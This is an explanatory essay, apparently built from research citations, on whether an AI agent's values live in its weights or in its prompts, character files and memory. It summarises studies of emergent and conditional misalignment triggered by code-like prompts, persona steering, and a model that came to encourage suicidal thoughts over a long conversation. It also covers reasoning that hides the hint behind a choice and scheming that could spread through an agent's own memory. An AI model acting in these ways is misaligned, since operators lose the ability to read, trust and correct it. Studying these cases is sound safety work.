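# Where the values of an AI agent reside: weights, prompts, memory and surrounding software

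## The parts of an AI agent and what is meant by its values

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. It can search a database, edit a file or place an order, then use the result to continue. The model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers set by training, determine the probability of each possible next piece of output for any input text. Everything else in the agent is its harness: standing instructions, a description of the agent's character, notes from earlier sessions, tools, and the code that connects these to the model. Model and harness together form a composite agent. People often speak of such an agent's values, meaning roughly what it prioritizes when two considerations conflict. Whether those values can change after release, and what exactly would have changed, depends on which part or combination of parts has them.

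Suppose a manufacturing firm runs a purchasing agent. Employees send it requests, and it compares suppliers, checks them and places orders. In March it asks every new supplier for references before it orders. In June it orders from new suppliers on the same day, because they deliver sooner. The model's weights are the same in both months. The firm's managers would naturally say that the agent has come to favour speed over caution. That description leaves open whether any values have changed and, if so, whether they are the model's, the agent's or the firm's.

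A similar but milder case occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that this change and two others left the underlying weights untouched. The complaints concerned the quality of the agent's work, so the case proves little about values, but it does show that a setting outside the model can shift an agent's balance between thoroughness and speed.

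### What the agent consists of

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything wrapped around the model, including the system prompt, accumulated memory and the control code. Some researchers say "scaffold" instead, and *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as equivalent. A deployed agent involves three parties. The provider trains and supplies the model, the operator (here the firm) configures and runs the agent, and the users (here the employees) give it tasks. The purchasing agent has the following parts.

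| Part | What it is in the purchasing agent | Who writes it | How often it changes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model that the firm rents | The provider, through training | With each new model version | The provider, or anyone if the provider publishes them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on budgets and approvals | The firm's technical staff | Every few weeks or months | The firm; usually not the employees |
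| Character file | A page describing a careful buyer who checks suppliers first | The firm, and in some products the agent too | Seldom, unless the agent can edit it | The firm |
| Memory store | Notes on suppliers and on what employees prefer | Mostly the agent | Daily | The firm, if anyone looks |
| Tools | Supplier database, e-mail, order form | The firm and outside vendors | Whenever a vendor updates one | The firm sees the descriptions, the vendor the code |
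| Orchestration code | The program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when to call it again | The maker of the agent software | With each software release | Anyone, if the code is open source |

Real products vary on nearly every row. The character file is often named SOUL.md, and the makers of agent software disagree about who may edit it. The template from OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent system, contains the line "This file is yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, and a request to tell the user about any edit. In Hermes, the agent software described in Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, a human approves what goes into the file. The operator doesn't always control the whole prompt. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that with OpenAI's programming agent Codex, the program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and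 the tool list, while OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message. Outside tool servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation.

The weights are the part of an agent that operators can read least. Even a firm that holds a copy sees only numbers. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) contrast the legible rules of older AI programs with the billions of uninterpretable parameters of a language model. The weights also tend to stay fixed after release, for practical reasons. Chen and colleagues point out that retraining after every session would cost far too much, and that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. However, weights need not stay fixed, since Hebbar and colleagues built a system that updates both the harness and the weights as it works.

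The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. The table counts the memory store as part of the agent, but one could also describe it as an external resource that the agent consults. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this boundary a design choice that affects performance, but make no stronger claim about where a mind ends. For the purchasing agent, the boundary includes the parts that the firm configures and the agent carries from task to task, and excludes the suppliers and their market.

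### One step of operation

An employee asks the agent for 400 electric motors by the twentieth of the month. Before the model receives this request, the orchestration code assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one step. In Hermes, the character file comes first, then the operator's instructions and any project files, then a snapshot of the stored memory and a profile of the user, along with details such as the time. The employee's request comes last. In Codex, each piece also has a role that determines how much weight the text should have. System messages rank highest, then the developer's, then the user's.

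The model now outputs either a message to the employee or a tool call, which is text that requests an operation such as a search of the supplier database. The orchestration code recognises the tool call, runs the search, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message instead. Bolin notes that a single request can involve hundreds of such steps, and that Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items when the text grows too long. The agent may also write to its memory store, for example that supplier B answered within the hour and that the employee was pleased.

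In compact form, one step looks like this:

a ∼ π_θ(a | c), with c = h(p, s, m, o)

- The letter a is the action, meaning the model's output at this step, and the sign ∼ means "drawn at random according to".
- π_θ is the model regarded as a policy, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The subscript θ stands for the weights, so other weights would give another rule.
- The bar means "given", and c is the context.
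- h is the assembly procedure, the part of the orchestration code that selects, trims and orders the text.
- The inputs to h are the system prompt p (with the tool descriptions), the character file s, the memory store m and the observation o, which covers the request, the conversation so far and the latest tool results.

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an equivalent expression, C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where A is the assembly function and the components include instructions, tools, memory and the user's query. Chen and colleagues also write π_θ with a c, but their c is the harness itself and their output is a whole episode of work.

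The formula shows how the purchasing agent could behave differently in June. With θ fixed, the same context always yields the same probabilities, though individual draws still vary. But m has grown since March, so c has changed, and the probability of an immediate order may have risen. Freezing the weights fixes how the agent maps contexts to probabilities, but not which contexts it encounters.

Stored text matters only if h passes it on. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a formal model in which storing an ingredient of an agent's identity is not enough to make it active. A commitment to privacy, for instance, counts as active if the word appears in the system prompt currently in the context, if a privacy document has been among the retrieved texts, or if the software has a privacy flag set. In existing products, too, stored text is not always active.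 A note that Hermes writes during a session is saved to disk at once but enters the system prompt only when the software rebuilds it, typically at the next session. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software by default truncates any file above 12,000 characters, and the missing part has no effect until the model looks it up. OpenClaw also withholds the character file from sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of a task. If the purchasing agent ran on OpenClaw and delegated the comparison of suppliers, the helper would work without the page about the careful buyer.

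The three changes to Claude Code fall in different places in the formula. One was a line in p that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic removed it after a later evaluation found a 3% drop with the line in place. Another was a fault that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so h delivered an o that contained less than the designers intended. The third, the lowered reasoning effort, does not appear in the formula because it is a setting that the software sends along with the text, but such settings still belong to the harness.

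The formula also covers only the model's output, which may differ from what happens in the world. If the firm's code refuses any order above €10,000 without a manager's approval, the model can produce an order for €50,000, but the order won't go out unless a manager approves it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, safety instructions in the prompt are advisory, and operators who want hard limits need tool restrictions and approval steps.

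### What "values" means

Psychologists use "values" to mean the fairly stable principles by which people rank their goals and settle conflicts between them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from that sense. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, treating values as priorities that hold across situations and show most clearly when they conflict. For example, an agent's choice of supplier shows whether it puts speed or references first when the fastest supplier has no references, but not when that supplier also has the best ones.

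Dong and colleagues turned this into a measurement. Each of their tasks contains an unstated conflict between two values, and a language model scores the agent's recorded steps against a checklist for each value, giving every item 0, 1 or 2. The scores are used to measure adherence, meaning how strongly the agent acts on a value, and priority, meaning which of two values it favours when they conflict. To rank the values, the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. In this model, value v beats value u with probability w_v / (w_v + w_u), where the w's are estimated strengths. If caution has strength 3 and speed strength 1, caution should win three conflicts in four. An agent's priorities can change while its average adherence to caution stays the same. For example, a purchasing agent might start skipping references whenever a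 deadline is close, but still ask for them as often as before over the whole year.

None of this requires consciousness or anything like a human inner life. Views differ on what would justify ascribing values to a system. The most modest view relies on behaviour alone. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output, while denying that AI systems have agency or beliefs in the way that people do. A more demanding view requires internal representations, which are states inside the system that stand for something, such as the risk of a bad supplier, and help to produce what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. A third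 view, which philosophers call interpretationism, holds that a system has whatever values best predict its conduct, including in cases that nobody has yet observed.

These views can lead to different conclusions about the same order log. Suppose the tool for requesting references broke in May and the agent has ordered without them since. Someone who goes by recorded behaviour alone might report that the agent's values had shifted towards speed. Someone who goes by prediction would expect the agent to resume the checks once the tool works again, and so would report no change. Someone who looked for internal representations would probably find the agent's handling of risk unchanged since March.

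### Bearer and carrier

A firm can have a policy of checking new suppliers, and a handbook can store that policy. We might call the firm cautious, but it would be odd to call the handbook cautious. The firm is the policy's bearer, the thing we ascribe the policy to. The handbook is a carrier, a component whose stored contents help determine the policy. A bearer may have several carriers. The habits of long-serving buyers and an order form with a compulsory box for references also carry the firm's policy, so it may survive if the handbook is lost.

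The same distinction applies to agents. The page about the careful buyer is one carrier of the purchasing agent's caution, and the weights are another, since the page would have no effect without them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes an equation that fits this picture, v = C(P, E), where v is the value that a model expresses, P is its weights, E is the prompts it receives, and C is the step-by-step reasoning that turns the weights and prompts into an answer. The equation describes what an expressed value depends on, but it leaves open whether the bearer is the model, a particular conversation or the whole deployed system. People who agree on every carrier can still disagree about the bearer.

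A configuration is a specific version of the weights together with a specific version of each part of the harness. Value drift is a change in a bearer's values after deployment that nobody decided on or approved. If a manager rewrote the character file in May to put delivery dates first, the June orders reflect a decision. If the agent's own notes about pleased employees were the deciding factor, the change may be drift. The firm's engineers can find out which carriers changed by comparing the March and June configurations, but they can't tell from the files alone whose values changed, because the files would be the same whichever bearer one has in mind.

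## The view that values are in the model weights

On one view, nobody's values changed between March and June, because the purchasing agent's only values are the model's, and the model's weights were the same in both months.

1. Values are priorities that hold across situations.
2. Of all the parts of an agent, only the weights turn text into a choice of what to do.
3. One character file leads to different conduct on different models.
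4. So the agent's values are in the weights. Prompts, files and notes are the circumstances in which the model acts.

The weights view treats the character file like a memo from a manager urging a human buyer to work quickly. The memo is part of the buyer's situation. Whether she then skips checking references depends on how much she cares about them, and a colleague with other priorities might respond differently to the same memo.

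These steps support the view less than they seem to. The weights do turn the context into probabilities, but a computer's processor likewise turns every program into action, and a firm's accounting rules aren't in the processor. The point about character files shows only that the weights affect conduct. If one model behaves differently under two character files, the files affect conduct too, and the same reasoning would place values in them. The view therefore needs evidence that the weights themselves contribute definite priorities in each situation, and that text in the context can't easily override them.

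### One survey, 106 models

Some of that evidence comes from survey questions rather than character files. *Do LLMs Have Values?* tests 106 models on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It asks each question in 625 settings, which combine five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. It converts the answers into scores on the ten values of a standard psychological theory, including power, security and benevolence.

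Models asked identical questions showed different value profiles. GPT-4.1 scored highest on stimulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro on universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and Claude Opus 4.6 on achievement. Training accounts for part of the difference. Developers first train a network to predict text, which yields a base model, and then post-train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Post-trained versions of three models gave more uniform answers than their base versions, and their average answers also shifted, in directions that differed between model families.

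The researchers use "rigidity" for a model's tendency to return to the same stance and "swing" for its fluctuation around that stance. Which values were rigid depended on how the researchers tried to shift them. When they raised the situational pressure, power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved. They also wrote prompts aimed at particular values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value, they judged that a prompt alone was enough to shift the value. Benevolence was among these in both models, although situational pressure had barely shifted it. Tradition resisted prompting in both. On a second dataset, four of the five combinations they had marked as needing retraining moved with a prompt. Reasoning step by step before answering made models 10 to 14% less sensitive to economic pressure,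 norms and hierarchy, but 13% more sensitive to risk.

So models given identical text differ, as the argument requires, but text overrode most of the values that the researchers tried to change. Larger models' values might be harder to change this way, and answering a survey question is different from placing an order with a supplier.

### Persona vectors and the default character

Other evidence comes from inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that tracks a trait such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a difference between two averages:

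v = mean(h | responses that show the trait) − mean(h | responses that show its opposite)

Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations h at one layer extend along v. They can also steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Runjin Chen and co-workers extracted such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from two small open models, and used them to predict and control the personality shifts that later training produced.

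Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. For every role they averaged the activations into one vector, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. When a model had no assigned role, its activations were almost at the evaluator end. The default character also varied by model, with Gemma's close to calm and methodical traits and Llama's close to patient and diplomatic ones.

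Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that initial training supplies the range of characters and post-training sets a default within it. They conclude that post-training holds a model only loosely to that default. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its default over a conversation with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers prevented this by keeping the model's activations within their normal range. Models stayed near their default during coding and other bounded tasks, so a purchasing agent may drift less than a companion chatbot.

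### Emergent misalignment

If a model's values are in its weights, then changing the weights through narrow training might change its behavior more broadly, and in some cases it does. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Its answers were misaligned in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call this broad shift after narrow training emergent misalignment.

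Nadaf looked for its source in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the model read identical responses, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Before any fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of directions from the differences in activations. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

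The result comes from one model, and the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than a change of character. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on insecure code also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the models' answers, because the versions with the educational framing were misaligned at least as often as those without it. Still, Nadaf found the directions by varying a system prompt, and fine-tuning depended on the same directions. If a prompt and a round of training can push a model towards the same character, it is harder to maintain the weights view that training sets values while a prompt only supplies circumstances.

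How far a given fine-tune shifts a model also depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the fine-tune used up:

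Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both ends need care, because the first model also lost general ability, and the fine-tuning method may have reached only part of the second model's unusual network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards, which also points to what the weights already contained.

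Domingues and colleagues also found that a single misalignment rate misses much of how fine-tuning changes a model. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two models can therefore have the same rate even though one has become more deceptive and the other more discriminatory.

Researchers can partly reverse such changes without retraining. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to between 20 and 25%, depending on the method.

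### Constitutions as training targets

Developers also shape a model's character on purpose. Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. These documents resemble the purchasing agent's character file, but the developers train the model until its responses fit the description. If the training succeeds, the model behaves as the document describes even when the document is not in its context.

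In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns one such value at a time. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained versions of four open base models on a single value each. They then tested these models in thousands of scenarios where two values supported different actions. When a value rose, they calculated the share of the remaining gap that training had closed, the same kind of ratio that Domingues and colleagues used.

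Training a model on one value also shifted others, and the wording of the values barely predicted which ones. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. The best method based on the models' activations reached 0.45, and the highest score possible for any measure of this kind was about 0.89. The effect of a constitution therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model already represents the values in it. Training a model to be more accommodating, for example, may also change its other values.

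*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is. The statement "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a character, while a rule like "whenever X, I do Y" covers only one kind of situation. This advice fits the definition of values as priorities that hold across situations. A Gemma model improved only after training on more than about two million tokens (short pieces of text).

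### Recognising a character

Frequent users of Claude sometimes remark that an unfamiliar text is "so Claude". In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what they recognise and draws two inferences from these judgments. He argues that if readers could still make them, by degrees and across unfamiliar tasks, after researchers had removed the brand name and Claude's favourite phrases, the best explanation might be a real character. By this he means an organised set of tendencies that lets people predict how Claude will respond to something new. Similarly, experienced listeners can recognise a guitarist's style in a solo they have never heard.

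The other inference is that if this character shows the same pattern in editing, disagreement and personal advice, a compact structure in the model's activations might explain why. Loi considers this more speculative. A persona vector is a direction that researchers obtain from one chosen contrast, so it may capture a few habits of style and miss the rest of a character. Representing the character might take several directions, or it might have no compact form. Nobody has tested either inference, and testing the one about activations on Claude would require Anthropic's cooperation.

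Even if both held, they would not show that the character belongs to the model. Another model with different weights could reproduce it, as could a human parodist. The familiar manner could also disappear while a conversation continued on the same model. Loi also lists rival explanations for what readers recognise, including system prompts and the user's part in the exchange. The argument gives a reason to think that character can be real and stable, but defenders of the weights view would still have to show that the weights are its only source.

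### Three objections to the model as bearer

The fine-tuning experiments make a good case that the weights carry values. The weights view makes the stronger claim that the model is what has those values. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons why the philosopher David Chalmers denies that we are talking to the model when we talk to an AI system: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies wildly between contexts. Each reason also applies to values, though some apply more strongly than others.

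A model in Chalmers's sense is a mathematical function, fixed by the network's design and its weights, and a function can't perform actions such as placing an order. This is a minor problem for the weights view, because we can ascribe values to a model as it runs on any number of machines, just as we can call a novel gloomy without specifying a printed copy. Identifying the bearer of the values with particular hardware would be worse, since one conversation may pass between servers and one processor may handle several conversations at once.

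The objection that models never change during use is weaker against the view that values are in the weights than against the view that our conversation partners are models. We expect a person to take in new information while talking, but we don't expect her values to shift. The difficulty is that if values are in the weights, the purchasing agent's values can't drift while its weights stay fixed, whatever accumulates in its notes. They would drift only if the weights changed, for instance when a provider's update has unintended side effects or when the agent retrains itself as it works. The firm's managers would have to say that the June orders came from the same values in different circumstances.

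Variation between contexts is the serious problem for this view. Targeted prompts changed most of the values that researchers tried to change in two models, and a long conversation turned Llama from a helpful assistant into a dangerous companion. If an agent puts references first or speed first depending on the remarks in its notes, the weights don't seem to hold either priority across situations. Beckmann and Butlin take the inconsistency of models as a reason to consider other bearers of values, such as a single conversation or a persona.

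### Values as a conditional pattern

A defender of the weights view can reply that this variation is part of the model's values. People's priorities also depend on circumstances. A buyer may insist on references from strangers but waive them for a supplier that a trusted colleague has recommended, and we would call this one coherent attitude. On this reply, a model's values are its whole pattern of responses across every possible context, which is the function π_θ from the formula for one step of operation. Suppose that with the March notes the agent chooses caution over speed in 75% of conflicts, and with the June notes in 25%. Both figures come from the same function, so on this view the agent's values have not changed.

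The reply keeps the conclusion but gives up the first premise, that values hold across situations. A priority that reverses with the content of a notes file does not hold across situations in the ordinary sense. The function also includes everything the model would do in any role, from consultant to villain, so anyone who says "this model values caution" has to specify which contexts they mean. And because almost any update to the weights changes some probability in some context, the defender needs a rule for which changes are large enough to matter.

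Testing also becomes much harder, because a model may misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training data. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3%. Another GPT-4o model, fine-tuned on recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to a remark about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. Further fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmless examples made models trained on insecure code look safe on the standard questions, but code-like cues still triggered misaligned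 answers.

On the conditional reading, the fine-tuned model had these tendencies all along, and the standard questions missed them. This reading is coherent, but it means that no finite test settles what a model's values are. That limit matters especially for agents, because a harness routinely requires answers in fixed formats and adds text that no questionnaire contains. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that a bare model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave. The model and the agent may differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

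One way out is to average over contexts, counting each in proportion to how often it occurs:

S(θ, D) = Σ_c D(c) · q(c)

Here q(c) is the probability that the model with weights θ puts caution first in context c, and D(c) is the share of the agent's decisions made in that context. Suppose that 80% of the purchasing agent's decisions involve notes like those from March and 20% involve notes like those from June. The average is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. With the proportions reversed it is 0.35, so the agent goes from mostly cautious to mostly quick. The weights are the same in both cases. Only D differs, and it depends on the harness as well as on the employees' requests.

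## The view that values are in prompts, character files and memory

A change in its notes can shift the purchasing agent from mostly cautious to mostly quick while its weights stay the same. That suggests looking for the agent's values in the text: the system prompt, the page about the careful buyer, and the notes on suppliers and employees. On this view, the purchasing agent's values did change between March and June, and the firm could find the change by reading the agent's files.

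### Beliefs and desires as sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defended a version of this view in a 2023 essay on what they call language agents, which are language models inside software that records the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents Park and co-workers ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each resident started with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. The software added everything the resident observed to a log called the memory stream. The model scored the entries for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One resident, whose starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do at the party.

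Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, identify the agent's mental states with such entries. They write that the best candidate for a belief that P is a sentence in the memory stream with the content P, and the best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence with the content "You desire that P". They support this with two theories of mind. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the sentence about the party gave the resident such a disposition. Interpretationists hold that an agent has a desire if the desire makes good sense of its conduct, and those conversations have little in common apart from the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the agent's thinking, while the files hold the beliefs and desires that it uses.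 On this view the agent is the bearer of the desires, and the sentences are their carriers.

*The Ann Arbor Architecture* (2025) gives a reason to think that an agent needs such sentences. It argues that a language model learns from contradictory data and so holds no consistent set of values, much like an "average" person with conflicting views. The text would then give the model a particular character that it otherwise lacks. The survey of 106 models is partial evidence against this, since models given identical questions had different value profiles.

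Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents should make AI much safer. Many AI systems learn their goals from a numerical reward, which may fail to capture what the designers want. Researchers once rewarded a system for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. The operator of a language agent can write that the red brick goes on the blue one and leave the rest to the model's common sense. Written goals should also carry over better to new situations. A system trained to open chests learned to collect keys for their own sake, whereas a language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough. Because a language agent also writes its plans in sentences, people could read them in advance, and a less capable AI system could screen them for danger. Goldstein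 and Kirk-Giannini started from an estimate that, if someone builds an AI system with general human-level abilities, there is about a 10% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results. They argued that language agents should lower such estimates by roughly a factor of ten. They found precise probabilities hard to assign, but worked through two illustrations, which gave 0.05% and, on much more modest assumptions, 1.9%.

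Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, came to a related view from cognitive science. In earlier essays he had noted that the simplest agent is a model that receives the same prompt at every step, telling it to act as a helpful assistant, pursue a certain goal and use certain tools. Because of this repetition, the prompt might become the strongest single influence on the agent's goals. An agent able to reflect on itself might then protect the written goal, much as people dismiss a sudden destructive impulse and try to prevent it from recurring. He also expected developers to add episodic memory, a store of past experiences that the software searches for ones resembling the present situation. He did not think prompting would be enough on its own and expected developers to combine it with training.

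His 2025 essay also warns that an agent might conclude, and save in its memory, that the word "people" covers some animals or AI systems. Its commitment to being helpful and honest to people would keep the same wording, but the agent would apply it very differently. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises the similar possibility that an AI system which schemes only occasionally at first might come to scheme consistently through updates to its long-term memory.

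These arguments and predictions have little experimental support of their own. The philosophers reasoned from the design of agents like those in Smallville, and Herd suggested that researchers test his claims in text-based virtual environments.

### What has changed since 2023

In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, because developers still decided what went into memory. Agents in Hermes now write notes for later sessions, and OpenClaw's template includes an invitation for the agent to revise its own character file. More of what shapes an agent is therefore text that no person wrote. This makes the view that values are in text more plausible, but it weakens the safety conclusions.

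Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the model inside an agent might have its own goals and serve them secretly, for instance by planning a party with a hidden purpose. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its output drives an agent, or how the agent works. Software now routinely gives the model both pieces of information. Codex sends the model a list of tools, and the OpenClaw template describes the agent's own files to it.

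They also argued that a model with fixed weights could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. This still holds for plans if someone reads the notes, but it doesn't hold for tendencies. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code misbehaved without notes when a prompt resembled that code, because the same weights produced the tendency at every call.

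### What the sentences leave open

A sentence in a file has no effect until the software puts it in the context and the model produces output from it. One reader of the 2023 essay imagined an agent whose software stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before use. If its files contained an instruction not to write a poem, it would write one. The philosophers accepted the example but replied that anyone who knows a particular agent's software can work out how its stored sentences translate into goals. That is a good answer to a simple reversal, but the translation also depends on the model. The line about checking suppliers first might lead one model to ask for references and another to look briefly at a website, and nobody can tell which by reading the weights.

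Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that human plans, too, depend on connections between neurons that nobody can read, and we can still explain what people do by their plans. The comparison is fair, but we have long experience of how people carry out their plans, while a firm that switches to a new model has to learn through testing how it will carry out plans.

Training can also make a model resist the text or misinterpret it. In the experiment on two small models, prompts alone did not shift every value. The 2023 essay itself cites evidence that models trained on human approval vary their answers with what they expect the user to think. An operator who states a goal in plain English avoids choosing a bad reward for the task, but the model that interprets the goal has already learned from rewards and might, for example, give too much weight to a note that an employee was pleased.

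An agent's written reasons can also mislead. In an experiment by Turpin and co-workers, which the essay discusses, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 received a hint about the answer to a question and sometimes argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The philosophers replied that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent's notes contain many hints. If the purchasing agent's notes mention that employees like fast orders, its written plan could make a reasonable case for supplier B and leave out the remark that decided the choice.

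Moving from desires to values raises a more basic difficulty. In June the page about the careful buyer still describes someone who checks suppliers first, and the notes record that employees liked same-day orders. Both sentences are in the context, but neither ranks caution against speed. If values are priorities that show when considerations conflict, that ranking is the value. The firm could add a line putting references before speed, but if an urgent safety part were available only from an unknown supplier, the agent would need another ranking. The ranking does depend partly on text, as a defender can point out, since the same model favours caution with the March notes and speed with the June notes. But another model might still ask for references with the June notes. So a sentence can carry a desire, while the ranking among desires depends on the sentences and the weights together.

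The argument from dispositions has a similar consequence. On that argument, the sentence about the party counts as a desire because the agent is disposed to act on it. If the purchasing agent no longer asks for references, the line in its character file is no longer evidence that it wants to, and a manager who read only the file would still think it was a careful buyer. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, goes further, arguing that both the outputs and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have beliefs and desires at all. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, writes that agents often pursue goals that diverge from their operators' intentions. Badly worded instructions could explain some of these cases, so the divergence alone doesn't prove that agents depart from the text they receive.

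Much of what guides an agent is also missing from its files. A goal of planning a party doesn't spell out that a host should invite the neighbours and ask what they enjoy, but the model can supply that from its training. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* argues that agents are predictable because the model simulates how a person would tend to behave in the situation that the context describes, so human psychology helps to predict its responses. If so, the predictable conduct in Smallville depends as much on training as on the memory stream. Adding files may also leave the model's faults in place. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents inherit the hallucinations, unpredictability and vulnerability to manipulation of the models inside them, and that people should not treat them as normal agents with coherent goals.

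### The worker with a notebook

The best reply to these objections compares agents to people who depend on written records. Herd describes people with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare result of damage to both sides of the brain, who cannot learn anything new. Such a person could still do simple office work by following instructions. Suppose that a purchasing clerk with this condition keeps a notebook containing her rule about references and a list of unreliable suppliers. A colleague who wanted to know what she would do next week should read the notebook. If someone secretly changed the list, her plans would change even though her brain had not. Some philosophers would count the notebook as part of her mind. Defenders of the text view can argue that the model in an agent is in the clerk's position at every call, since it retains nothing from the previous call.

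The comparison works well for beliefs, plans and specific rules but less well for general priorities, because the clerk still has whatever honesty or impatience she had before the injury. Another clerk with an identical notebook might handle an unforeseen case differently. A more detailed notebook leaves fewer such cases, so the text view fits an agent with thorough instructions and routine work better than one with a short prompt and wide freedom.

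The clerk also decides when to consult her notebook. In many agents, the software controls when stored notes are retrieved, and it can fail to retrieve the relevant one.

### Stored rules and active rules

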